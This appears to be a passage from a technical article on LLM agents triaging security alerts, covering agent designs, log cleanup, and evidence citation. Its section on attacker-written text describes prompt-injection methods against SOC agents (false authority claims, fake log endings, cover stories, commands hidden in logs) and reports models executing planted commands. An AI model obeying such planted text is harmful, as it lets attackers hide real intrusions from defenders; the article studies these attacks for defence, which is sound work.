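|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then answers | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result, up to five calls | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
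| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes questions to check its verdict, answers them and revises | 158 (70.2%) |

Using more tokens per alert did not reduce missed attacks. Direct-Prompt used about 5,000 and missed the fewest, while Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and missed the most.

ReAct and Direct-Prompt both closed attack alerts far more often when they retrieved no records. ReAct closed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which it retrieved no records (98.6%), but only 47 of the 155 for which at least one search returned records (30.3%). Direct-Prompt closed a smaller share in both cases, with 44 of 55 closed without records (80.0%) and 47 of 170 with them (27.6%).

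In this test, an empty search did not make an attack less likely, so it was not a good reason to close an alert. Across the five strategies, agents closed an alert 1,148 times without retrieving any records. In 211 of these cases (18.4%), the alert came from an attack. Attacks make up 18.0% of the sample, so the agents would have done about as well by closing alerts at random. Their searches had a *d* close to zero, or harmless alerts produced matching records about as often as attacks did.

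Further searching often led to worse decisions. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some alerts may be harder, which would produce both more empty results and more wrong closures. However, Direct-Prompt and ReAct made similar decisions on the 120 attack alerts for which both retrieved records. Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. ReAct did worse than Direct-Prompt partly because it ended up with no records more often.

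However, a rule against closing alerts on empty results would have prevented at most about a third of the errors. The five strategies wrongly closed attack alerts 602 times, and in 391 of those cases the agent had retrieved records.

Four of the five strategies also gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Direct-Prompt showed no difference. The gap may arise partly because harmless events leave fewer related records. But closing an alert ends the investigation, while an analyst reviews an escalated one, so an agent should search more thoroughly before closing, which none of the five designs required.

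The tools were good enough to catch most of the attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five strategies, and at least one strategy escalated each of the other 199.

### Asking the model to check itself

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both have the model review its verdict with its earlier reasoning still in the context. Self-Refine's review repaired 16 wrong verdicts but broke 79 correct ones, and Chain-of-Verification's review repaired 25 but broke 132.

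Self-Refine raised false alarms from 8 to 65 and caught only slightly fewer attacks. Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67, which is far more serious for a SOC than 57 extra alerts to read. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, 74 of them without retrieving any new record, so the model was mostly reinterpreting evidence it had already seen.

Self-review works better when the model has something definite to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers without outside feedback. One task was to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to solve but easy to check. Revision made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of these problems and fixed far more wrong answers than that. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, it made a correct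 answer wrong in up to 13.25% of cases. In triage, it is easy to check whether every required search ran and covered the whole window, but hard to check whether an alert is a real attack. A SOC can reasonably ask a model to review its list of searches, although ordinary code can do much of that more reliably.

Reviewing in a new session removes the earlier reasoning, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. They were not significantly better than a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1% after Song excluded a run with records of doubtful origin. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), found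 that a strong reviewer model from another developer caught partly different errors but did not score significantly higher overall.

### How AIDA investigates an alert

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid the problems they had found. It separates searching for evidence, proposing a verdict, criticizing that verdict and making the final decision. Three of its four agents use a language model, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary code. The agents share a ledger, a file where they can add entries but can't change or delete them.

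1. The Strategist reads the alert, decides what evidence it needs and sends a search request to the Executor.
2. The Executor checks the request, runs the search and retries temporary failures. It writes the outcome to the ledger as one of three types: records found, no records found, or call failed.
3. The Strategist continues until it has enough evidence or has made five requests. It then commits to a verdict, cites the ledger entries that support it and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The design treats an empty result as an unresolved gap unless it helps to establish a harmless explanation.
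4. The Adversary receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing, and it rates the strength of its objection.
5. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It can close the alert, escalate it, or order another round and name the evidence to look for. After the third round it has to decide.

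The standard for closing an alert is deliberately stricter than the standard for escalating one. The Judge may escalate on concrete evidence of malicious activity, but to close an alert it needs either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify stopping.

The Judge's actual prompt is looser than this description. The Judge may close an alert if its content shows no sign of attack tools, reconnaissance or unusual behaviour. Under the prompt, finding no related threats is not enough by itself, but there is no list of searches that the Strategist must have completed. A login with a stolen password can look ordinary, so the Judge could close the alert after very little investigation.

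AIDA missed far fewer attacks than the five strategies (a false-negative rate of 3.1%) but sent more alerts to analysts (18.4%). It caught 86 of the 91 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt had closed and 23 of the 26 that all five strategies had missed. It made an average of 4.8 tool calls before closing an alert, compared with 2.3 before escalating one. Three of its seven misses were log lines that also occur in harmless activity, differing only in timestamp and process number.

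AIDA was still more likely to close an attack alert when a search came back empty, but this rarely happened. Only ten of its attack investigations included an empty search, compared with between 97 and 208 for each of the other strategies. AIDA closed four of those ten alerts and three of the other 215. The Strategist's prompt recommends trying other search terms after an empty result, but this can't be the main reason for the improvement, because so few searches came back empty. The published comparisons don't show whether the improvement came from the Strategist asking better questions or the Executor handling them better.

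An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents on average. The Illinois supercomputing centre had nearly 14,000 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, so investigating all of them would cost roughly $1,500 a day.

### A mail login and a second attack

In one published investigation, a rule fired on a successful login to Dovecot, a mail server, by the user rebecca.blake from an internal address. The Strategist found seven successful logins to the account in three minutes, decided that they looked scripted and proposed escalating with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. It rated its objection at 0.85. The Judge agreed with the Adversary and closed the alert, which was in fact harmless.

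The verdict was right, but the evidence for it was weak. There were no failed logins, which makes password guessing less likely, but an intruder who already had the password would log in on the first try. The internal address does not rule out an attacker who controlled a machine inside the network. The mail program was a plausible explanation, but nobody confirmed it. All 433 alerts of this type in the sample were harmless, so the test could not show whether the same reasoning would also close an alert on a stolen account.

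A stricter rule also has a drawback, because it sends analysts more alerts. If AIDA had escalated all 433 logins for lack of a confirmed explanation, analysts would have received more than half of the sample. One more search would often be enough to decide whether to escalate. If the same account has connected from the same computer in the same bursts every working day for a month, the logins are much more likely to come from a mail program, although an intruder who had been there all month could leave the same pattern.

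Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second simulated company with different attack activity, without changing the prompts. This sample had 337 alerts, 20 of them from attacks. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. It closed all 124 Dovecot login alerts, after the Judge had reversed the Strategist on seven of them. With only 20 attack alerts, the 5% false-negative rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 24%.

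In the missed alert, an attacker was trying long lists of web addresses to find hidden pages. The Strategist searched for the one path named in the alert, but the attacker had requested that path only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge all accepted this as sufficient. A search for the attacker's source address would probably have shown the other requests. Because the query did return a record, a rule that applies only to empty results would not have caught the mistake. A search tool should leave the original alert out of its results, or at least out of the count.

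### Where the improvement came from

AIDA's low false-negative rate does not appear to come from the debate between its agents. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, all of them harmless alerts that the Strategist would have escalated. If the Strategist's verdicts had stood, AIDA would have missed the same seven attack alerts and raised 43 false alarms instead of 12.

With GPT-4.1, the Judge also never asked for more evidence, though it could. Every investigation ended in the first round, so this test provides no evidence that extra rounds help. Among other models, GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven wrong verdicts in later rounds and spoiled no correct ones, while Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 and spoiled 33.

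Tsegai and colleagues tested how much each role contributed by removing some of the roles on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of which came from attacks. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Roles that used a language model | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
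| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone did nearly as well as the full system, and the 95% interval for the difference in F1 (−0.004 to 0.093) includes zero. The full system significantly outperformed only the version in which the Adversary made the final decision. A SOC that cares most about missed attacks might prefer the Strategist and Judge without the Adversary, because that pair missed two fewer attacks than the full system and used less than half the tokens. However, a difference of two alerts could easily be chance.

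The Adversary and Judge may still be worth paying for. Together they used about 30,000 extra tokens per alert. At AIDA's average price per token, they removed 31 false alarms from the full sample for roughly $4 each, which is less than most SOCs would pay an analyst to read one.

Most of the reduction in missed attacks must therefore come from differences between the Strategist and agents such as ReAct. One possible cause is the Strategist's prompt, which describes closing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and states that suspicious content in the alert can justify escalating even if no other record supports it. The paper prints AIDA's prompts but not those of the five other strategies, so readers can't tell how much the instructions differed. The researchers also adjusted AIDA's prompts on 170 alerts from the same simulated company, though they excluded these alerts from the results.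 Running ReAct with the Strategist's prompt would be an easy way to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the design, but none of the published comparisons does this.

The instruction about the alert's own content suits this sample particularly well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 187 came from a rule for web requests that the server had answered with an error, and another 33 came from a rule for repeated errors caused by one source. No harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed everything else would have outperformed AIDA without running a single search:

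| | AIDA | Two-rule filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts caught, of 225 | 218 | 220 |
| False alarms | 12 | 0 |
| False-negative rate | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Investigation load | 18.4% | 17.6% |

A SOC couldn't use this filter, because choosing it requires knowing the answers in advance, and harmless visitors to a real website cause such errors all the time. But it shows that the sample barely tests whether an agent can gather evidence. The filter would miss only five attack alerts, almost certainly the three from service scanning and the two from privilege escalation, in which an attacker gains greater control of a machine. AIDA caught one of the five.

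The sample is still evidence against the five other strategies, because they closed many attack alerts that the crudest filter would have caught. The findings are good evidence that agents misuse empty results and that a model reviewing itself in the same context can make its verdicts worse. They are much weaker evidence that AIDA would recognise an attack when the alert looks ordinary and the verdict depends on what the agent finds elsewhere.

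### A checklist for closing an alert

A written standard for closing alerts also helps human analysts. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) notes that tier-1 analysts rely mainly on tacit knowledge and that their analyses can differ greatly, so analysts in the same SOC may disagree about what justifies closing an alert. The standard should let an agent close an alert only if it has found a harmless explanation or completed a stated set of searches.

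To close on a harmless explanation, the agent should meet all of these conditions:

- It cites a record that identifies the cause, such as a change request, a backup schedule or an authorised scan.
- The record matches the host, account and time in the alert.
- The cause accounts for everything in the alert. An authorised scan explains a burst of failed requests, but not a successful login afterwards.
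- No retrieved record contradicts the explanation.

To close on completed searches, these conditions apply:

- The SOC has listed in advance which searches this type of alert requires and what an attack would show in each.
- The coverage table confirms that each source includes the host and the whole time window, and the usual delay has passed.
- Every query ran and returned its full result. A result that contains only the original alert counts as empty.
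- For every empty result, a control query returned records that the agent knew were there.
- No search returned a sign of an attack.
- The searches would together reveal enough real attacks to bring the remaining probability below the SOC's limit for this type of alert.

If the agent can't meet either set of conditions, it should escalate the alert and name the condition that failed. Ordinary code can check coverage, query status, result limits and control queries, and keep the ticket open until those checks pass. A model or a person has to judge whether a cause accounts for the whole alert.

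The password-guessing alert on web-07 fails the coverage condition because the server's login records have a gap, so the agent has to escalate it even if a search finds no successful login. If the log were complete and the control query returned the known failed logins, the same empty result would count as evidence that nobody had guessed a password. The agent could then close the alert if the remaining probability was below the SOC's limit.

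## Noisy records and text written by attackers

An agent can have complete logs, run every required query and still reach the wrong verdict because the records are misleading. They may contain errors, such as a wrong timestamp or a duplicate entry, or text that an attacker chose. Ordinary code can correct many of the errors before the model reads the records, but it can't verify that the attacker's text is true.

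### Cleaning up the records

For each common kind of noise, a program can take a corrective step that works the same way every time.

| Noise | Typical mistake | Step before the model reads the records |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Five failed logins look like ten. | Keep one copy of each event identifier. |
| Wrong clock or time zone | An effect seems to come before its cause. | Convert all times to UTC and correct known clock errors. |
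| Reassigned address | The agent blames the machine that has the address now. | Look up which machine had the address at the time of the event. |
| Parsing errors | A value ends up in the wrong field. | Check each record against the expected format, set aside those that fail and report how many there were. |
| Truncated result | A few rows look like the full result. | State how many rows matched, how many the tool returned and in what order. |
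| Routine activity that resembles an attack | A backup looks like data theft. | Add a description of what is normal for that machine and account. |

Duplicates often arise when a log collector gets no confirmation that a batch arrived and sends it again. Deleting every row that looks identical is risky, because a password-guessing program can produce several identical rows within a second. A program should delete a row only if its event identifier has already appeared, and label other identical rows as possible duplicates. It can merge genuine repetitions to save space if it keeps the count and the first and last times.

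Clock errors matter most when the agent is working out what caused what. Suppose a web proxy records that a laptop downloaded a program at 10:03:00. The laptop's clock is two minutes slow, so its log shows the program starting at 10:01:30. The program seems to have run before it was downloaded, so the agent may look for a different origin. The SOC can estimate the clock error from an event that both machines record, such as a connection between them, and correct the start time to 10:03:30. If two events are closer together than the remaining uncertainty, their order should be marked as unknown.

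Even well-documented research data contains noisy records. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of staged attacks in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. The documented times often differed from the log times by seconds, so the researchers also had to match file names, process numbers and addresses.

Networks usually assign internal addresses to machines for a limited period, called a lease. The address in a record refers to the machine whose lease covers the time of the event. If no lease covers that time, the program should return "unknown" instead of the current holder. Banstola and colleagues' agent did this kind of lookup when it traced the traffic to rt-guard.com.

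Identity data can prevent many false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the logs of a large technology company and tested software that combines weak signals about the same person or machine. Without the device inventory, the software raised 64% more false alarms because it treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated.

### A false accusation

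In this invented example, a rule fires at 09:40 UTC on 18 November because the internal address 10.4.2.17 has read more than 200 payroll files on a finance server. The agent starts work at 11:00. It looks up the address in the list of connected devices and finds a sales representative's laptop. It then searches the server's log for the address and gets 50 rows, all showing reads of payroll files. The agent reports that the sales representative copied payroll data without a business reason, and it recommends locking the account.

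| | What the agent saw | After preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The sales representative's laptop | The finance department's archiving computer, which had the address from 06:00 to 10:20. The laptop received it at 10:25. |
| Rows | 50 | The newest 50 of 1,240 |
| Files read | Payroll | Contracts (390), invoices (540) and payroll (310), in that order |
| Known routine | None | A monthly job that archives these three folders, due at 09:00 on the 18th |

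The corrected records fit the archive job. If the job's own log records a run on that machine at that time, the agent can close the alert.

Correcting only one of the two errors would not have been enough. With the right machine but only 50 rows, the archiving computer would seem to have read nothing but payroll files, which does not match its purpose. With all 1,240 rows but the wrong machine, the sales representative would seem to have copied three folders instead of one.

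### Raw logs or a compact format

A program can also rewrite logs in a shorter form. Anand and colleagues tested how this affects five models on a benchmark of 51 attack and harmless scenarios. They compared the operating system's raw output with a compact "edge" format, in which each line contains a subject, an action and an object, such as a program reading a file. In the largest triage scenario, the conversion reduced 1,229,728 lines to 5,198.

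The table gives F1 scores for three of the four tasks. For the fourth, the researchers could test only one attack in both formats. "Persistence" means finding what an attacker set up to keep access to a machine.

| Model | Triage: edge | Triage: raw | Persistence: edge | Persistence: raw | Data theft: edge | Data theft: raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
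| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with raw logs on all three tasks, and Llama 4 Maverick did better with the edge format. The other models had mixed results. These scores come from very few attacks (GPT-5 mini's triage scores of 0 and 1.00 depend on the same three), and the models date from 2025, so the results don't establish which format is better. A SOC should test both formats with the model it plans to use.

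The number of lines in each request can also affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all five data thefts when it read the edge format 400 lines at a time, but only two with 200, 800 or 1,600 lines. Anand and colleagues found little effect on most other tasks.

The models raised many false alarms. In a second set of logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless chunks as attacks, compared with 12 for GPT-5. Nineteen false alarms were common to at least four of the five models, and in 18 of these the models relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". Telling the models that this task ran regularly on that network would have given them less reason to flag it.

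### Describing what is normal

ANCHOR, a system described in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), gives the model this kind of information. The researchers examined published reports from an earlier system, OCR-APT, and found that OCR-APT mistook routine activity for attacks. For example, it interpreted vmstat, a standard monitoring tool, as reconnaissance.

ANCHOR investigates in five steps:

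1. A detector trained on harmless activity finds unusual interactions in 15-minute windows and links windows that share rare ones.
2. A program merges repeated interactions between the same two objects, keeping their number and time range.
3. The model reads the activity around one process, along with descriptions of normal interactions on that network, rules about risky file access and the findings confirmed so far. It rates the activity as likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious.
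4. If the rating is "suspicious", the program looks up what is normal for each object involved. An object with no entry raises the rating to "highly suspicious". Otherwise, the model decides again with the extra information.
5. Only highly suspicious findings enter the case record, which the model consults when it reads later activity.

Zheng and colleagues tested both systems with DeepSeek V4 Flash on logs of staged attacks. In one dataset, ANCHOR found 14 of 16 indicators of compromise (traces such as malicious files and addresses), while OCR-APT found seven. In another, ANCHOR found all seven indicators and OCR-APT found five. ANCHOR assigned only six of the 16 indicators in the first dataset to the right stage of the attack, and OCR-APT assigned four.

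Without the descriptions of normal activity or the case record, ANCHOR also found only seven of the 16 indicators. The descriptions of normal interactions helped most. Of five routine activities examined more closely, the model at first rated four as suspicious, and the lookup in step 4 cleared all four.

Canale found a similar benefit from context. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite no longer received details such as a person's role, usual hours and on-call status, the share of attacks that still reached analysts fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false positives.

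New software has no entry in ANCHOR's descriptions of normal activity, so it can easily look like an attack. An intruder who was already present when the SOC recorded those descriptions may look normal. On two Android datasets, ANCHOR found only three of 14 and seven of 18 indicators. A mistaken finding in the case record can mislead later steps, so each finding should list the records behind it, and the program should remove the finding if those records are corrected. ANCHOR's cost was modest, at $0.67 for a day's logs in the first dataset, although OCR-APT cost less than a cent.

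### Grouping a flood of alerts

Even accurate alerts can mislead an agent if there are too many of them. LOGOS groups related log events before a model reads them. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (Mysore, 2026) tested LOGOS on IT outages, so the results apply to attacks only by analogy.

LOGOS extracts identifiers, such as disk and task numbers, from warnings and errors. It links events that share an identifier and occur within two hours of each other, and ignores identifiers that appear almost everywhere. It then connects each identifier to the nearest earlier one that appears in the same event. The resulting trees suggest how a fault spread.

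In the week before an outage, the companies' own tools raised a median of 1,658 alerts, while LOGOS produced a median of 12 groups. With these groups, Gemini 3.1 Pro fully or partly diagnosed 20 of 25 outages, compared with nine when it read raw warnings and errors. However, the raw logs had a median size of 55 GB, so the model saw only the last part of them. LOGOS also added a list of affected subsystems after the model had answered, and that list could count as a partial diagnosis. Full diagnoses rose from four to ten. On 12 smaller open-source cases, where the raw logs fitted into the prompt, full or partial diagnoses rose only from ten to 12.

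Mysore also compared the two inputs in five case studies. In two of them, the model built a confident but false explanation from unrelated raw alerts. In one, it blamed network hardware for a configuration fault.

LOGOS had to shorten its output for the model. A limit of 1,600 entries reduced the average share of relevant items LOGOS kept from 76% to 46%. A SOC that limits an agent's input should measure this loss on past cases.

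LOGOS keeps only the largest group of connected faults, which made it discard the root cause in three of the 25 outages. Doing the same in a SOC would be dangerous because an intruder may leave only a few records, so a SOC should keep the small groups too. LOGOS also orders events by time, so an uncorrected clock error could make an effect look like a cause.

### Text that attackers write

A record's text can still be false after its time and owner are corrected. Attackers can choose file names, web requests, attempted usernames and the text of emails, which the logs copy unchanged. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that they can also choose the object names and request parameters in cloud storage logs. An attacker can put text in the SIEM without having access to it, because even a rejected request can be logged.

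The model reads text written by attackers in the same prompt as its instructions and may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term passive prompt injection. According to *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, the agent may dismiss a real attack, investigate a decoy, fail to finish its analysis or use its tools as the attacker wishes.

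Direct commands are often the least effective kind of planted text. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added text to 120 synthetic attack records per test and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small older model. Orders to ignore its instructions never made the model label an attack benign, but false claims to speak for the SOC's staff did in 68% of cases. Summaries were even more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict distorted 96% of them, usually by making the model omit or downplay the attack.

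Canale tested newer models. Planted commands led Flash-Lite to close one attack case and Gemini 4 to close none. Cover stories, which offer an innocent explanation for the activity, worked better. In this test, another model wrote a cover story, received the verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. A real attacker would rarely see the verdict, so the later attempts are close to a worst case.

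| Model | Closed without planted text | Remaining cases closed after one attempt | After four | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | Not tested |

Each model closed at least as many cases without any planted text as it did after the first cover story. Defending against planted text is therefore only part of making an agent's verdicts reliable.

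### Marking and filtering the text

The simplest defence is to label each field and tell the model to treat the contents as data, not instructions. Pandey and Bhujang compared this with two stricter versions, one that also replaced suspicious phrases and one that also limited the model to a fixed set of answers.

| Defence | Average success of planted text | False authority, when labelling records | Imitated log structure, in summaries |
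|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% |
| Fields marked as data | 17.3% | 15% | 75% |
| Marked, with suspicious phrases replaced | 13.2% | 22% | 27% |
| Marked, with fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work, because they include kinds of text that rarely worked even without a defence. Limiting the model to fixed answers had the best average but did worse than marking alone against false claims of authority. It prevented the model from writing a misleading explanation, but the model could still choose the wrong answer.

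Commercial filters are a weak safeguard against malicious commands hidden in logs. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid 32 such commands in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Microsoft's filter detected one and Google's detected none, although both detected the same commands outside the logs.

Marking and filtering do little against a cover story, because it contains no instruction. Canale's prompt already told the models to treat every field as untrusted. The remedy is to check the story against a source that the attacker can't write to. If a command line mentions a maintenance ticket, a program should look up the ticket in the ticket system, and the ticket must meet the usual conditions for a harmless explanation. Text that an outsider could have written should never count as a harmless explanation.

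A stricter option is to keep free text away from the model. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a log format that replaces such text with a reference to the original. All 50 injection attempts against each version of the system failed, though with so few attempts the true success rate could still be about 6%. The drawback is that file names and command lines are often important evidence. A less drastic method may be enough in some systems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on agents that manage computer clusters, where cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked planted text without harming normal performance.

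### Limiting what planted text can achieve

Since no filter catches everything, the SOC also has to limit the damage. Shah gave eight models tools for running commands and asked them to investigate and fix problems in the cloud. The rate at which models carried out the planted command exactly as written ranged from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When the prompt told the models only to report findings, the rate was below 2% for seven of the eight, but Llama still carried out the command in 30% of runs.

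A model could recognise planted text and still act unsafely. Sonnet detected it in 72% of runs, but in 19% it still issued other commands that counted as dangerous under the test's criteria. In at least one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the most obviously malicious part of a command and executed the rest. Shah recommends giving agents only the tools they need and requiring human approval for changes.

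Tool execution should also stay outside the model. In Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA, the Executor accepts only structured search requests and returns only the fields needed for the investigation. Planted text can't make such a system delete a file, because no valid request does that. It could still lead the agent to follow a decoy until the query budget runs out, or to close the alert.

A fixed policy can also protect some verdicts. In Canale's full system, the most severe alerts went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. The system detected 127 attacks in three simulated runs, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model answered. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in three further runs. When Canale used cover stories for seven attacks, Gemini 4 closed an alert in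 two cases, but both of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open.

### Test records with planted text

A SOC can measure its own exposure by adding text to attack alerts that the agent handles correctly, in a field that an outsider could write to. It should run each alert several times with and without the text, because some verdicts will change anyway (about 10% in Canale's test of planted commands). The added text should include cover stories and false claims of authority, since testing only direct commands could make the agent look much safer than it is. If the agent writes summaries, a person should check whether they still mention the attack, because a summary may be misleading even when the label is correct.

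The test should also record how often planted text backfires. Flash-Lite called the case malicious for 85% of the cover stories that Canale tried, and Gemini 4 did so for 81%. An agent that notices text addressed to it should report that record as evidence, because ordinary users have little reason to write messages to a SOC's software.

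## Linking each claim to a log record

Analysts usually read an agent's report without opening the logs behind it. If the agent reports that a laptop contacted a malicious server, the analyst needs a quick way to find the record of the contact and check that it involved that laptop. Raw query results at the end of the report don't help much, because the analyst has to work out which row supports which sentence. The agent should write its findings as separate claims, each linked to the records that support it, and a program should check the links before anyone reads the report.

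### What a claim should contain

A claim is one statement that a reader can check on its own. "The laptop downloaded a program and ran it" contains two claims, and a web proxy's record of the download supports only the first.

The table shows a claim from the payroll example, in which the address 10.4.2.17 passed from the finance department's archiving computer to a sales representative's laptop before the agent looked it up. The identifiers and field values are invented.

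| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The archiving computer read a payroll file on the finance server at 09:40 UTC on 18 November. |
| Kind | Observed |
| Record identifiers | fileserver/88213 (the read) and leases/4127 (the address lease) |
| Query and time window | Reads by 10.4.2.17 on the finance server, 09:00–10:00 UTC. Leases for 10.4.2.17, 06:00–11:00 UTC. |
| Quoted values | source = 10.4.2.17, folder = payroll, time = 09:40:02; device = FIN-ARCHIVE, lease = 06:00–10:20 |
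| Contrary evidence | The list of connected devices shows a sales laptop at this address, but the laptop received it at 10:25. |

An observed claim states what the records contain, even if it takes several records to establish. An inferred claim, such as "These reads were part of the monthly archive job," adds a step of reasoning. An assumed claim, such as "The job ran with its usual settings," has no record to support it. Agents should mark their assumptions because a verdict may depend on one that the analyst knows to be wrong.

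*MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that identifies attack techniques in published malware reports. The system separates observed behaviour from background, defensive advice, speculation and descriptions of what the malware can do. A SOC agent also has to distinguish what a program can do from what it did. A threat-intelligence page may show that a program can steal passwords, but the agent needs the SOC's own logs to establish that the program stole any from a particular machine.

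The verb in a claim also has to match the record. For example, a record of a login attempt doesn't support the claim that someone logged in. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), which deals with checking the work of long-running agents, lists differences that can disqualify a piece of evidence, including those between planned and executed, attempted and succeeded, and read and modified.

The query and time window matter most when the agent claims that something did not happen. A claim such as "No one logged in successfully" has no matching record, so the agent has to cite the search, the log's coverage and the control query. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule in SAURON, a system that judges whether AI assistants completed their tasks.

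### Identifiers, originals and hashes

A citation such as "row 3 of the login search" may point to the wrong record if someone repeats the search and gets the rows in a different order, so the agent should cite each event's permanent identifier instead. If the SIEM doesn't assign one, the program that imports the logs can create it.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) describes a program that gives each row in a phone's databases an ID, so that a claim can be linked to the row that supports it. The program computes a hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if the data it is computed from changes, from the device's identifier, the file path and the database name. It keeps the first eight characters of the hash and adds the table name and row number. For example, row 42 of a WhatsApp message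 table gets the ID 788492af_messages_42.

Eight characters of the hash are enough for the 2,864 databases in the test, where the chance that any two share the same eight is about one in a thousand. With a million log sources, a SOC would expect more than a hundred pairs that match, so it should keep the full hash. Row numbers are safe only in a frozen copy, since a live table can change.

This kind of identifier locates a record but can't be used to detect changes to it. If someone edited row 42, its identifier would stay the same. To detect the edit, the SOC needs a second hash, computed from the raw record when it arrives. This second hash can't replace the identifier, because two failed logins in the same second may produce identical lines and therefore identical hashes.

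*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends stating what an evidence mechanism supports, assumes and leaves open. In its example, an organisation hashes the record of a human approval and anchors the hash externally. This supports the claims that the record still matches the version the organisation committed to and that the commitment existed by the time of the anchor. It does not establish that the approver understood the request.

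The SOC should keep the original text of each record next to any cleaned version. In the phone study, the raw database field contains the email address heisenbergercarro@gmail.com, but the language model's cleaned version is heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, with a confidence of 10 out of 10. The missing letters may be a misprint in the paper. If the model did drop them, the identifier would still lead to the right row, and an analyst would find the mistake only by comparing the cleaned version with the original. The SOC should also copy every cited record into the case file, because the SIEM may delete it before anyone reopens the case.

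### Claims that need several records

The payroll claim needs both records because the file server's log links the files only to an address, and the lease links that address to a device. She et al. give an example common in SOC work. A domain name, a web request and contact at regular intervals may together support the claim that malware is receiving commands from an attacker's server, though each alone has many harmless explanations.

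The agent should state what each record contributes. Otherwise, a long list of citations can look convincing even if a necessary link is missing. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* separately scores whether a record directly states a necessary fact and whether the records together cover the whole claim. Agents often omit some of the records a claim needs, and even the best model in APTInvestBench cited enough records for fewer than half of the attack steps it could have established.

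### Five checks, in order

The checks below start with the cheapest. A claim that fails one doesn't need to go on to the next.

| Check | Example of a failure | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The identifier resolves. | The agent mistyped or invented it. | Code |
| 2. The agent retrieved the record. | The record exists, but no search returned it. | Code, using the search tool's own log |
| 3. The quoted values match. | The report gives port 443 and the record gives port 80. | Code |
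| 4. The host and time match. | The address belonged to another machine at the time. | Code, if the lease and clock data are complete |
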